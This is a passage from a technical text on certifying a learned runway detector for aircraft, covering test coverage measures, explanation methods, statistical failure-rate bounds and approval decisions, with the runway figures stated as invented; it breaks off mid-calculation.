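If a cell has no misses in 300 frames, the upper bound on its miss rate is 1%. With only 12 frames, the bound is 22%, the same as the miss rate measured in the glare region. A cell with 12 frames and no misses could therefore be as bad as the worst region the applicant has found. The bound is even higher if the frames come from one approach.

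Unlabelled recordings can help identify where to look next. In *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image*, Pohland and Tomlin (2024) estimate how likely a network is to be right about an image, then locate the parts of the image that lower the estimate. Their competency score is the estimated probability that the predicted class is right if the image resembles the training data, multiplied by the estimated probability that the image does resemble the training data. If these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4, the score is 0.36.

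They compared five ways of finding the responsible parts. Three of them crop, isolate or alter pieces of the image and compute the score again. Another measures how strongly the score reacts to small changes in each pixel. The most accurate overall used a second network, which tries to fill in a hidden piece of the image from the features that the classifier uses. If the result differs greatly from the original, that piece is probably unfamiliar to the classifier. The tests used images with parts that were absent from the training data:

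| Unfamiliar part | Pixels sorted correctly | Unfamiliar pixels found | Flagged pixels that were unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronauts and structures on a simulated moon | 96% | 89% | 94% |
| The digit 2 on a 20 km/h sign | 92% | 58% | 26% |
| Surroundings of a pavilion in a park | 76% | 79% | 85% |

The 92% for the road signs overstates how well the method found the digit. The digit takes up only a small part of the picture, so a method can sort most pixels correctly without finding it, and about three quarters of the flagged pixels were false alarms. Pohland and Tomlin suggest that the 2 looked too much like the familiar 3. Ordinary heatmaps did worse at finding unfamiliar objects. On the moon images, Grad-CAM marked only 33% of the unfamiliar pixels, which might be expected because it is designed to show what supports an answer.

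The applicant could run such a method on thousands of unlabelled landings recorded by airlines, and have people label the frames in which it flags something on or near the runway as unfamiliar. The applicant would first have to adapt the method, because Pohland and Tomlin tested it only on classifiers that assign one label to a whole image. They also leave properties such as overall brightness to future work, so the method might flag a snow plough beside the runway but miss dim winter daylight that was absent from the training data.

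## Measuring coverage of the domain and of the situations that matter

A search for failures provides no evidence about untested conditions, so an authority also needs to know how much of the declared domain the tests covered. Coverage measures divide the amount the tests examined by the amount they should have examined. Most of the disagreement is about what to count. Developers of automated cars often count miles driven in simulation. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that even a very large number of miles is insufficient without evidence that the simulation includes the many kinds of road, traffic and weather, and that simple, relevant coverage criteria probably do not exist for such vehicles.

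The runway applicant's first table is small enough to compare the measures by hand. It has five attributes and 144 cells, because the applicant had not yet added the approach lights. In this comparison, the distance bands end at 1, 2, 4 and 6 km in all weather. All figures for the runway detector are again invented.

### Cells, pairs and volume

Cell coverage is the number of cells with at least one test, divided by the total number of cells. If 99 of the 144 cells contain at least one test approach, coverage is 69%.

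A cell with one frame counts as much as a cell with a thousand, but even 12 frames without a miss are too few to rule out a miss rate as high as the one in the glare region. An authority should therefore ask for a minimum number of approaches in each cell before counting the cell as filled.

The number of cells also grows quickly. Six more yes-or-no attributes would turn 144 cells into 9,216. Testers often count pairs instead, on the assumption that one or two conditions are enough to cause most failures. A value pair combines one value from each of two attributes, such as a wet surface and a low sun. With 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2 values, the ten possible choices of two attributes give

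12 + 12 + 8 + 8 + 9 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 4 = 77 pairs

EASA's Objective LM-16 anticipates pair coverage, as Stefani, Christensen and colleagues note in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026).

Pair coverage takes few tests because each test fills ten pairs. One of the 77 pairs, the farthest distance band with low visibility, cannot occur because the system switches the detector off beyond 4 km when visibility is below 8 km. Twelve well-chosen tests can fill the other 76. The applicant could then report complete pair coverage after testing 12 cells, or 8% of the grid. At least one of those tests would have a wet runway under low sun. But the glare also requires the sun to be in front of the aircraft, and it might be behind the aircraft in every test that has the other two conditions.

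Bands can also hide gaps inside a cell. The low-sun band runs from 6° to 15°, and two tests at 14° and 14.5° would fill it. Engineers can detect the gap by estimating the share of the domain's volume that lies near a test. They pick many random points in the domain and count how many have a test within a chosen distance. With a distance of 1°, the two tests cover only the stretch from 13° to 15°, which is 22% of the band.

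That result depends on the chosen distance, and on how engineers weigh a degree of sun elevation against a kilometre of visibility. The number of tests needed for volume coverage also grows quickly as attributes are added. If each test covers a fifth of the range of every attribute, it covers 0.2^5, or 0.03%, of a five-attribute domain, so complete coverage takes at least 3,125 tests. Stefani and colleagues review related measures examined by Hirschle and colleagues. A measure based on the convex hull of the samples doesn't increase when new samples fall inside the hull, and one based on spheres around the samples can exceed 100% if the radius is too large.

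### Weighting by exposure

Aircraft encounter some cells more often than others. Exposure-weighted coverage is the share of expected flight hours spent in filled cells. Suppose tests have not reached 33 of the cells that aircraft can reach, and these empty cells account for 0.5% of flight hours across an airline's network. Coverage is then 99.5%. At the northern coastal airport, the same cells might account for 8% of flight hours, which lowers coverage there to 92%. The applicant therefore has to recompute coverage for each new operator, and an authority should ask for the lowest value at any single airport.

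Such weights help to set priorities, but they are least certain for rare conditions. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, suggest a large safety margin. To ignore only situations with a true probability below 10^-6, testers might have to include everything they estimate at 10^-8 or more, because some supposedly rare situations will be more common than estimated.

Exposure also determines whether a dataset is representative, meaning that conditions appear in it as often as the applicant expects them in operation. Stefani and colleagues show how far this can differ from coverage. In their data from a simulated collision-avoidance system, the difference in altitude between two aircraft filled about 90% of its bands. But most records lay within 500 ft of zero, while the target distribution extended to about 2,800 ft on either side. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler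 divergence

D = Σ P × ln(P/Q)

where P is the target share of a band and Q is its share in the data. A perfect match gives 0. The altitude data scored 1.04, and they treat anything from 0.5 as a failure. Part of the mismatch came from the target itself, which they had assumed from expert knowledge, and they acknowledge that real encounters are concentrated near small altitude differences.

Suppose 20%, 50% and 30% of the runway detector's landings take place under low, medium and high sun, and the test data contain 5%, 60% and 35%. The divergence is 0.14, which is "good" on their scale, although low sun is only a quarter as common in the test data as in the landings. Their second measure, Cramér's V, is the square root of the sum of (Q − P)²/P over the bands. Here it is 0.38, which is "poor". They require both measures to be acceptable, so this dataset would fail. The thresholds are their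 own guidance values, since EASA prescribes none.

EASA names a standard statistical test for this purpose, the chi-squared test. Stefani and colleagues applied it to 1.97 million rows of simulated data, and it rejected even a parameter that matched its target almost perfectly, because with so many rows even negligible differences become statistically significant. An authority should therefore ask how large a mismatch is, as well as whether a test detects one.

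A representative dataset can contain too few frames of a rare condition to measure the failure rate there. If low sun on a wet runway makes up a thousandth of flight hours, a representative set of 10,000 frames contains about ten frames of it. Adding many more would make the set unrepresentative. The applicant can keep a separate test set for rare conditions, or collect extra frames in rare cells and weight each cell by its exposure when computing the overall error rate.

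### What situation coverage counts

Alexander and colleagues describe a delivery robot that leaves the road to avoid a pile-up and skids towards a group of children because it does not recognise the snow on the grass. Testing every line of code and every requirement would not expose the fault if none of them deals with snow. They propose a measure called situation coverage, which counts the external situations in which people have tested the robot.

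The worked example is a simulated car at road junctions. Roads can leave a junction in four directions and at least one must exist, which gives 2^4 − 1 = 15 junction shapes. The car can meet four types of road user: cars, bicycles, lorries and pedestrians. If the tests must include each shape and each type at least once, there are 15 + 4 = 19 cases to cover. If they must include each type at each shape, there are 15 × 4 = 60. The larger set requires tests where a lorry swings wide at a T-junction, for example, which a car that doesn't account for the length of lorries might not handle.

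Every box depends on the assumption that the system behaves, or at least fails, the same way throughout it. Alexander and colleagues call this a uniformity hypothesis, and they consider a coverage figure unconvincing without a theory that supports it. Explanations can test the hypothesis. In the runway detector's low-visibility boxes, some heatmaps highlighted the runway edges and others the approach lights. The detector was reaching the same output in two ways, so one test could not represent a whole box, and the applicant was right to split the boxes.

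If testers mark a situation as covered when they design the test, a map with a crossroads and a lorry counts even if the car never meets the lorry there. Alexander and colleagues prefer to check coverage during the run. Similarly, a test flight planned for low sun may meet cloud, so the applicant should assign frames to cells from the recorded conditions, not the flight plan.

They also warn that testers can fill all 60 boxes without running the tests that reveal the faults, because speed, timing and direction also matter. They think it is unclear how much confidence a figure below 100% should give. They recommend situation coverage mainly as a check on tests that people have chosen for other reasons. A program that generates tests might fill each box with ten different runs.

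### Tests against random generation

If situation coverage is useful, tests that aim for high coverage should find more faults than randomly chosen ones. Researchers at the University of York have tested this several times by planting known faults in simulated vehicles.

Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, compared coverage-based and random testing on a simple simulated car that had to find a target on a road map. They described each map by three distances, such as the distance from the car's start to the target, and divided each distance into six levels, giving 216 cells. The coverage method generated 20,000 random maps and ran only those that filled an empty cell. The random method ran every map it generated, for the same computing time. Both methods ran each map once with each of seven planted faults, and the experiment was repeated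 five times.

| Average result | Coverage method | Random method |
|---|---|---|
| Maps run | About 170 | 218 |
| Cells filled | About 80% | 36% |
| Planted faults found overall | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Faults found per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that revealed all seven | About 27% | About 20% |

Hawkins and Alexander call this a very slight advantage for coverage, but even that depends on how one counts. Multiplying maps by faults per map gives about 860 detections for the coverage method and 980 for the random one in the same time, though many repeated the same faults. In another series with coverage between 38% and 68%, coverage explained only about 17% of the variation in how often runs revealed a fault.

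They had expected a clearer result and looked for reasons. The car was immature, and about a third of runs ended in an accident even without a planted fault. To make the planted faults stand out, they had chosen seven that were easy to trigger, so better coverage could improve detection only a little. The coverage method's largest gains were on two faults that appear only while overtaking. Its maps had longer routes, so the car probably overtook more often. This suggests that part of the small advantage came from longer drives rather than from more varied ones.

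*Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2021) used CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator. A car with one camera met another vehicle at a T-junction, in one of 12 encounters and under eight environmental conditions, each with six levels. These combine into about 20 million situations, far too many to run, so the coverage method balanced each attribute separately by favouring the values it had used least. This method and a random one each made 100 runs without a planted fault and 100 with each of three faults. Without a fault, both had 30 collisions. With the three faults, the coverage method had 58, 51 and 37 collisions, and the random method had 69, 54 and 40. The largest gap, 58 against 69, is about 1.6 standard errors, so chance could explain it.

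Tahir and Alexander argue that balanced testing still has value because it gives more reliable failure rates. Random selection may test an encounter only once, so a single failure would give a failure rate of 100%. This is a fair point, but the balanced rates are also rough, because 100 runs over 12 encounters leave only about eight for each. If the true failure rate were 30%, the standard error would be 16 percentage points.

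These faults were severe. For example, one made the car ignore another vehicle unless the detector was 95% confident, instead of the normal 70%. Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, expected coverage to do better with subtler faults, so they lowered that threshold to 80% and made the other two faults milder. Random generation still did better overall, and they found no advantage for this form of situation coverage. For one of the planted faults, the coverage method recorded fewer collisions with the fault than without that fault. They attribute this to the car's simple software and single camera, and it shows that background failures could mask a fault's effect.

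Simple probability explains much of this pattern. If a fault appears in a tenth of all situations, 50 random tests have a 99.5% chance of finding it, so careful selection adds almost nothing. If it appears in a thousandth, the chance is 5%. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives the example of roundabouts, which testers who choose routes at random are unlikely to cover sufficiently. Situation coverage should help most with rare conditions in mature systems, provided that the table includes those conditions. Hawkins and Alexander make a similar prediction, but the York experiments on cars did not test it.

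Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) later applied the method to a drone that surveys a mine, in *SCALOFT*. They combined five conditions with two values each, such as normal light or darkness, into 32 cells. They also derived three faults from HAZOP guide words. "Late", for instance, became a three-second delay in detecting a person. All three faults led to safety violations that the monitoring software recorded. The study had no random baseline, so it does not show that coverage helped. However, the drone also collided with a bar in total darkness when no fault had been planted, so listing darkness as a condition did lead the team to a real weakness. The researchers acknowledge that their approach does not settle how much coverage is enough.

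These results make an empty cell more informative for an approval than a filled one. An empty cell shows for certain that nobody has tested that condition, while the experiments give little reason to think that raising coverage from 60% to 80% will uncover more faults.

### Situations that can occur and situations that matter

Since many cells are irrelevant or nearly identical, an applicant might want to measure only sensible situations. The term "sensible-situation coverage" has no settled definition, and people could understand it in two ways. It could mean coverage of realistic situations, those that can occur in operation. It could also mean coverage of sensitive situations, where a change in conditions is likely to affect the system's output or the safety of the aircraft. The same test flights can produce very different figures:

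| What the applicant counts | Cells filled | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All cells | 99 of 144 | 69% |
| Realistic cells | 99 of 132 | 75% |
| Sensitive cells | 15 of 30 | 50% |

The realistic count leaves out the 12 cells that combine the farthest distance band with low visibility, where the detector is off. Removing them raises coverage by six points without another flight, so the applicant should give the authority a reason for every cell it removes. Here the reason depends on an accurate weather report. If an airport reports 9 km of visibility when the true figure is 7 km, the detector stays on beyond 4 km in conditions marked as impossible in the table. A few simulated tests of that error would be worthwhile. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a runway dataset covering hundreds of major airports with several runways, labels each runway as inside the ODD or in an extended ODD, so testers can count the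 two kinds separately.

The sensitive cells are those with a wet surface and either a low sun or the farthest distance band. Twenty-two of them have a low sun, where the detector is known to fail. The other eight are in the farthest band with a higher sun, where the runway is so small in the image that a reflection could cover it. Half of the sensitive cells were empty, which the 75% coverage figure does not show.

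Alexander and colleagues agree that testers should in practice consider what is likely to cause problems for a particular system. But they caution that people don't always know what is difficult for a system, and that if they did, they would already know where most of its faults were.

Proma (2026), in *Targeting the Right Situations*, gives some evidence for concentrating tests on sensitive situations. Expert rules assigned the mine drone's situations a risk score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for conditions such as poor light in narrow tunnels. One method tested only situations that scored above 0.7, and the other chose situations at random. Each method tested five altered versions of the flight software, with ten runs per version. Risk-guided testing detected the alteration in 48 of 50 runs (96%), and random testing in 12 of 50 (24%).

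The difference is large, but the study is small, and Proma reports no control runs of the unaltered software in the high-risk situations. Since an unaltered drone had already crashed in the dark mine, some of the 48 detections may be crashes that would have happened anyway. The experiment also measured how well the tests found faults in dangerous conditions, and the risk-guided method could completely miss a fault that appears only in good light.

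Explanations can help identify sensitive cells by showing which attributes the system reacts to. The experts who wrote the mine rules had to guess what would cause problems for a drone, whereas the runway applicant's heatmaps pointed to reflections, and simulated changes confirmed that reflections mattered. Testers of conventional software can measure coverage inside a program because they can read its source code. A 2016 blog post by Foretellix, a company that makes verification tools, suggests that explanations could partly replace the source code that a learned system lacks and let testers use them to measure coverage.

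The same post describes how explanations can mislead. A program explained that a bird in a photograph was a Laysan albatross because of its large wingspan, hooked yellow beak and white belly. But the program had learned to write such sentences from human descriptions, and the classifier might have relied on the water in the background. Foretellix calls such statements "pseudo-explanations" and thinks they would still be somewhat useful for coverage.

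Using explanations to decide what to count could do harm. Suppose the applicant had wrongly concluded from the heatmaps that worn markings caused the runway detector's misses. It would have listed the cells with worn markings as sensitive, filled them all and found few misses, while wet runways under low sun remained largely untested. It could then have reported 100% coverage of the sensitive cells and a low miss rate, and both figures would have seemed to confirm the explanation. That argument is circular, because the applicant would have used the explanation to choose the tests that were supposed to check it.

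The applicant can avoid this circularity by reserving some of its test flights for cells drawn at random from all 132. If the detector misses 1% of runways in the supposedly sensitive cells and 2.4% in the random sample, the list is wrong. It also helps to use explanations only to add cells to the list, never to remove them, because a mistaken removal can hide a failure region, while a mistaken addition only wastes some flights. For example, the applicant's second group of failures involved the farthest band and worn markings, which adds six dry cells to the list. If they are all empty, coverage of the sensitive cells falls from 50% to 15 of 36, or 42%. That drop is no reason to penalise the applicant, because it results from an honest search for weaknesses.

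Choosing tests only by the failures already found creates a related problem. Proma and Alexander criticise an earlier York method, SASSI, because its search followed the safety problems it encountered instead of situation coverage. Such a search may find many failures, but they consider it hard to argue from its results that the testing was thorough. An authority should therefore see coverage of both the realistic and the sensitive cells.

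### Neurons and groups of explanations

Other measures count activity inside the network. A neuron is one of the network's small computing units, and it counts as active when its output exceeds a chosen threshold. Neuron coverage, which the testing tool DeepXplore introduced in 2017, is the share of neurons that at least one test has activated. If the test images activate 950 of a network's 1,000 neurons, neuron coverage is 95%. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where a line of code that no test has run may contain an undiscovered fault.

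The analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage is weak because a neuron does not correspond to a separate piece of behaviour. Two neurons may each be active in some test while the combination that causes a failure never occurs. Coverage also depends on the threshold above which a neuron counts as active, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 could raise coverage without any new images. In 2020 Harel-Canada and colleagues generated tests that deliberately increased neuron coverage. These tests found fewer defects, and their images looked less natural. High neuron coverage is therefore poor evidence of thorough testing, and an authority has no reason to set a target for it.

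An applicant could instead group similar explanations, such as "heat on the runway edges" and "heat on the approach lights", and measure the share of groups that contain labelled test images. The groups have to come from other data, such as airline recordings, because every group formed from the test images would contain at least one of them and coverage would always be 100%. If the heatmaps from those recordings form 14 groups and labelled test images fall into 11 of them, coverage is 79%, and the recordings in the other three groups are the ones to label next.

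This measure has some promise because explanation groups have already revealed shortcuts and failures, including the classifier that used the borders of aeroplane photographs. Those cases show that a group can expose a fault, but not that test sets covering more groups find more faults. Showing that would require planting faults and comparing the method with random selection, as the York researchers did for situations. The number of groups also depends on the clustering settings, and an unfaithful explanation method produces groups that have little to do with how the detector works.

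### Situations that nobody has recorded

Every measure so far needs a list of things to count, and the list may be incomplete. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures by de Gelder and colleagues that address part of this problem. The first is the share of the operational design domain that recorded driving scenarios cover. The second is the share of recorded driving data that fits the list of scenario categories. The runway applicant could use the second measure by asking people to note anything unusual in recorded landings. If 6% of landings show something without a row in the table, such as a parallel taxiway or roadworks, the table describes only 94% of landings.

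Recordings can also help estimate how often crews will meet a type of situation that the recordings do not contain. The method goes back to wartime codebreaking by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If a sample contains many types that occur only once, there are probably more types that it missed. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation belongs to an unseen type is

U = N₁ / n

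where n is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once.

Suppose an airline provides recordings of 400 landings, and the applicant sorts them by light, weather, runway condition and airport layout. Twelve types of situation occur exactly once. The estimated chance that the next landing belongs to an unseen type is 12/400, or 3%. If N₂ is the number of types that occur exactly twice, here nine, an approximate standard error is

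√(N₁ + 2N₂ − N₁²/n) / n = √(12 + 18 − 0.36) / 400 ≈ 0.014

An estimated 3% of landings occur in situations that the recordings do not contain, with a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 5.7%. For an airline with 100,000 landings a year, 3% is about 3,000 such landings in the first year.

The calculation is valid only if the recorded landings are a random sample of future ones. The applicant therefore can't include test flights it chose to fill empty cells, or count ten frames from one approach as ten observations. If it recorded landings only in summer, the estimate doesn't apply to winter landings, however small it is. The result also depends on how finely the applicant sorts landings into types. If it ignores airport layout, a landing beside a freshly painted taxiway counts as a familiar type, and U does not include it.

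The list can be incomplete even when the estimate is zero, because a type of situation that occurs in one landing in 10,000 has a 96% chance of being absent from a sample of 400. The estimate also doesn't show what the unseen situations are or whether the detector would fail in them. It is useful for deciding whether to keep recording. If U falls from 3% to 0.2% as the sample grows, further recordings from the same airports will add little, and the applicant would learn more by recording at different ones.

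## Deciding on approval and its conditions

Once the authority has the domain table, the failure regions and the coverage figures, it decides whether crews may use the runway detector based on the applicant's assurance case. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how developers start from the hazards of the whole system, work out how each component could contribute to them, and derive safety requirements for that component. The case then links each requirement to evidence that the component meets it.

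In this structure, an explanation has to support a particular claim. "Reflections cause most of the missed runways when a low sun shines on a wet surface" is a usable claim because it predicts what will happen when the reflection disappears. "The heatmaps look sensible" is not usable because it makes no such prediction. For each claim, the applicant should also write down in advance which finding would show that the evidence no longer supports it.

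### What an explanation can support

An explanation has to do the least when an applicant uses it to find a limit, because it only has to suggest a condition to test. The test results are then the evidence for the limit. Heatmaps led our invented applicant to test the system in glare, but the 66 misses in 300 fresh frames established the failure region. If the heatmaps had been unfaithful, the applicant would have wasted some flights, but the measured miss rate would still be valid.

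A claim about what causes the failures needs more evidence, because the explanation is part of the argument. The applicant has to check that the explanation is faithful to the system, then test whether removing the supposed cause stops the failures. This is worth doing because knowing the cause helps predict failures in untested conditions. If reflections cause the misses, a dry runway with glossy new sealant may cause them too, even though the domain table lists it as dry.

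An explanation cannot prove a failure rate, because it describes how the system produced an output and contains no count of errors or operating hours. Two detectors could produce the same heatmaps on a thousand images and still differ a thousandfold in their error rates, because the difference might appear only in images that nobody has examined.

| Claim about the runway detector | What the explanation adds | What must accompany it | What would defeat the claim |
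|---|---|---|---|
| It fails more often on wet runways under low sun | Suggests the condition | Miss rates on fresh approaches inside and outside the region | Similar miss rates on both sides |
| Reflections cause these misses | Shows a response to the bright patch | Faithfulness checks; removal of the reflection, with a control | The misses remain without the reflection, or the control restores as many detections |
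| It needs approach lights in low visibility | Separates detections that use the lights from others | Edited images; flights with the lights on and off | Equal detection rates with the lights off |
| Undetected wrong positions occur less than once in 10,000 flight hours | Nothing directly | Enough representative hours | Too many wrong positions, or hours that don't represent operation |

### What practitioners expect

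Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts between January and March 2024, who held two main views on certification. One group expected explanations to matter little, either because certifiers can set performance thresholds instead or because explanations of complex systems will never be robust and complete enough. The other group, which included people who had used explanations successfully, argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, so a method that finds defects early should be part of it even without a numerical score. But this group also saw explanations as a small piece of evidence beside testing and formal verification, and wanted human inspectors to remain involved.

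The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Both could accept the heatmaps that led to the glare region, but they wouldn't accept heatmaps as proof that no other region exists.

Certifiers have so far checked whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard and assumed that the evidence itself is correct. Two interviewees pointed out that this assumption can fail with explanations, because a manufacturer may unknowingly submit an unfaithful heatmap. Fresz and colleagues see two possible solutions. Manufacturers could guarantee that their explanations are correct, which is hardly possible with current methods, or certifiers could examine how the manufacturer produced them, which takes expertise that many certifiers lack. An authority can do the latter by recomputing a sample of heatmaps on the final network.

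Another interviewee pointed to the "competent programmer hypothesis", the assumption that safety software does not fail in completely unpredictable ways because a competent person wrote it. Certifiers of ordinary software rely on this assumption, often without stating it. Nobody wrote the runway detector's decision rule, so the applicant needs other grounds for believing that its errors follow a pattern. Confirming the cause of a failure region provides such grounds for the failures inside it, but not for the misses that no rule describes.

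The interviews are modest evidence. All participants came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland, and the researchers recruited them through their own networks. Since opinions converged, Fresz and colleagues expect that more interviews with similar people would add nothing, but the participants may well have agreed because they came from the same networks. The study also recorded participants' expectations rather than measuring whether certifiers make better decisions when they see explanations.

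A later summary by Fresz, Brajovic and Huber in *AI Certification* concludes that certification will rest mainly on analysing how developers built the system. It draws on the same 15 interviews and an earlier study of documentation, so it is not independent confirmation. Such an analysis can also miss failures, because a team can follow a sound process at every step and still train a detector that fails in glare.

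### Explanations as a path to certification

Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, propose a much larger role for explainability, as a "pathway to formal certification and auditing", and compare it to the inspection of a structure. A test score measures how well a model did on past data. They argue that if explanations also show that the model uses physically meaningful features, it has probably learned the real mechanism and is more likely to work in new conditions.

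They propose that certifiers use explanations in three ways: compare them with known physical laws, watch how they change when the system is under stress, and treat inconsistent explanations as a sign that the model is uncertain. The stress tests are the most convincing, since explanations have already exposed shortcuts that were not visible in test scores, such as reliance on the padded borders of the aeroplane photographs. Physical laws help less with a runway detector than with a model of airflow, because few laws apart from perspective determine what a runway looks like. Inconsistent explanations may be a poor sign of uncertainty, because the explanation method may itself be unstable or become less faithful outside familiar conditions.

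Meaningful features are weaker evidence of reliable behaviour than Vinuesa and colleagues suggest. A detector may rely on the runway's edges, as an expert would want, and still fail because a reflection hides them. The comparison with structural inspection has a similar weakness. An engineer who measures a crack in a wing can use tests of the material to calculate the wing's remaining strength, but no formula can calculate an error rate from a heatmap.

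Vinuesa and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can be illusory and need validation, and they report no certification trial. Their proposal is a good reason to include explanations in an assurance case, but it gives an authority no basis for accepting fewer tests in return.

### Certifying without explanations

In *Certifiable AI*, Landgrebe (2022) argues that certifiers should not rely on explanations, because nobody can give a causal account of a network with millions of parameters and heatmaps offer only a subjective impression of how it works. He proposes that engineers instead build a system as a chain of steps, specify and test it, and make the last step follow fixed rules based on established knowledge. His example is a chatbot for an electricity company. Software translates a customer's sentence into logical formulas, a theorem prover compares them with a list of known requests,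 and a rules engine passes anything unmatched to a person.

As Landgrebe says, the guarantee holds only if the translation into formulas is correct. In a perception system, translating pixels into "runway here" is the hard part. A fixed final rule can still help. For example, a rule that rejects any reported centreline more than 50 m from the surveyed one would catch a taxiway 200 m away that the system mistook for the runway. But it would accept an error of 30 m, which would put the reported centreline off the pavement of a runway 45 m wide.

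His case against explanations is also too sweeping. Switching off the reflection in the simulator supported a limited causal claim about the runway detector, which was enough to choose an operating condition even though nobody has a full causal account of the detector. He also says that deep networks learned to use the source tag on horse photographs, but the classifier that relied on it was the older, simpler one.

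Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, replace explanations with statistics. The authority first sets δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure, and ε, the range of disturbances that the system must withstand. Testing then proceeds as follows:

1. The applicant draws images that the network classifies correctly.
2. A program adds many random disturbances within ε to each image and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer.
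3. If these confidences follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical transformation, the program calculates from the curve how likely a wrong answer is to exceed a set confidence.
4. It averages the results over all images and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is no greater than δ.

The scheme requires the authority to state openly how much risk it accepts, and a third party can repeat the test without seeing inside the network. But the scheme starts from correct outputs, so it would leave out the 22% of frames in the glare region that the runway detector already misses.

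The margin causes another difficulty. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, which makes very few assumptions about the data. For a margin t and a permitted chance α of being wrong, the number of images needed is

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

With α = 0.05 and a margin of 10^-4, n is about 150 million. Levy and Perl mention a limit of 10^-9 at 99% confidence and note that developers can calculate the sample size in advance, but do not give the result. A margin of 10^-9 at that confidence requires 2.3 × 10^18 images, which would take about 73,000 years to process at a million images per second. They acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and could reject systems that are safe enough.

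Their worked example, an emergency braking system, contains no measured results. It also compares a probability per disturbed image with a limit per hour, which are different quantities. Levy and Perl explicitly leave explainability to other instruments, but their scheme needs something like it because someone has to choose ε. An authority that considered blur and sensor noise but not reflections would certify the runway detector against the wrong disturbances. Explanations can help with that choice, and the statistics can then measure how often the detector fails under the chosen disturbances.

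### Thirty thousand hours without a failure

The claim that undetected wrong positions occur less than once in 10,000 flight hours needs a direct count. If such errors occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

The applicant wants enough failure-free hours that a detector at the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through them. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 with λ = 10^-4 gives

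T = ln(20) / 10^-4 ≈ 30,000 hours

One error during the test raises the required test time to about 47,400 hours, and two raise it to about 63,000. Showing that the whole system meets the "hazardous" limit of 10^-7 per flight hour would take 30 million failure-free hours. This is one reason engineers divide such a limit between components that don't fail together.

A good detector can also fail the test. If its true error rate is 10^-5 per hour, ten times better than the limit, it still has a 26% chance of at least one error in 30,000 hours. The applicant and the authority therefore have to agree in advance on how far the applicant may extend the test. If the applicant keeps adding hours until the results look acceptable, a detector that is no better than the limit has more than a 5% chance of passing.

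The unit of the error limit needs the same care. Suppose the detector runs for 100 seconds on each approach. On one-hour flights, 30,000 flight hours contain 30,000 approaches but only about 830 hours of detector operation. On ten-hour flights, they contain 3,000 approaches, so the same limit per flight hour would allow ten times as many errors per approach. An authority can prevent this by also setting a limit per approach.

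Getting representative hours is the hardest part. The invented detector described earlier errs at 10^-5 per hour almost everywhere, but at 0.05 per hour when low sun shines on a wet runway, which happens in a thousandth of flight hours. In 30,000 hours it spends 30 hours in that condition, where it would be expected to make 1.5 errors and has a 22% chance of making none. Even 30 hours without an error would only show, at 95% confidence, that the error rate there is below 0.1 per hour. An airline that flies mostly to the northern coastal airport could not take the 30,000 hours as reassurance.

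The failure search has to come first because it shows where the average error rate would mislead. The applicant can then exclude those conditions or count errors in them separately. If the applicant finds two errors in its recorded flights, excludes the conditions in which they happened and calls the remaining hours failure-free, it has produced that result by choosing what to exclude. The authority should therefore count only hours recorded after the applicant set the exclusions.

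### From frames to hours

Outside the glare region, the detector misses the runway in 0.84% of frames. An approach contains 1,000 frames at ten frames per second, so on one-hour flights the detector misses about eight frames per flight hour. A missed frame is not a hazard when the system briefly continues from its earlier positions, or when it reports "no runway found" and the crew responds. If every missed frame were counted as a hazard, the rate would be 84,000 times the limit.

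The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A detector that gives a wrong position in one frame out of 10,000 may seem to meet a limit of 10^-4, but with 1,000 frames per flight hour it produces a wrong frame every ten hours. To obtain a hazard rate, the applicant has to follow the errors through the rest of the system. Here is an invented calculation for a better detector:

| Step | Result per flight hour |
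|---|---|
| One frame in 100,000 has a wrong position | 0.01 wrong frames |
| Wrong frames come in runs of 20 on average | 0.0005 runs |
| One run in four lasts long enough to pass the smoothing filter | 0.000125 runs |
| The comparison with surveyed coordinates misses one run in ten | 0.0000125 undetected wrong positions |

The result, about 1.3 × 10^-5 per flight hour, is within the limit, but each step of the calculation needs its own evidence. Consecutive frames are not independent, because the sun that spoils one frame is still there a tenth of a second later. An applicant who treated them as independent could claim a far lower probability of failure. If five wrong frames in a row defeat the filter, multiplying their probabilities would give (10^-5)^5, or 10^-25.

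### Four possible decisions

Suppose the applicant excludes the glare region and then records the detector's output on 32,000 one-hour airline flights without showing it to the crews. The applicant compares the output with the aircraft's satellite position and finds no undetected wrong runway position in the remaining domain (all numbers invented). The upper bound on the rate is 3.0/32,000, or 9.4 × 10^-5 per flight hour.

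The authority cannot approve all 240 cells on this evidence, because the flights support approval only under the conditions that the applicant kept. In the glare region, the rate of undetected wrong positions, 0.05 per hour in the invented example, rules out approval. The 22% miss rate there would not rule it out by itself, since crews notice missed runways and can land by other means.

Narrowing the domain removes 40 cells and leaves 200. The operating condition could read "do not use on a wet runway when the sun is less than 15° above the horizon". This includes sun elevations below 6°, where the detector is off anyway. An exclusion works only if the people who must apply it can tell when the condition holds. Crews can look up the sun's elevation, but a runway report can be out of date after a shower.

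The authority can calculate how reliable the observation has to be. At the northern airport, a tenth of flight hours fall into the excluded condition. If crews fail to recognise a share q of them and use the detector anyway, the rate there is

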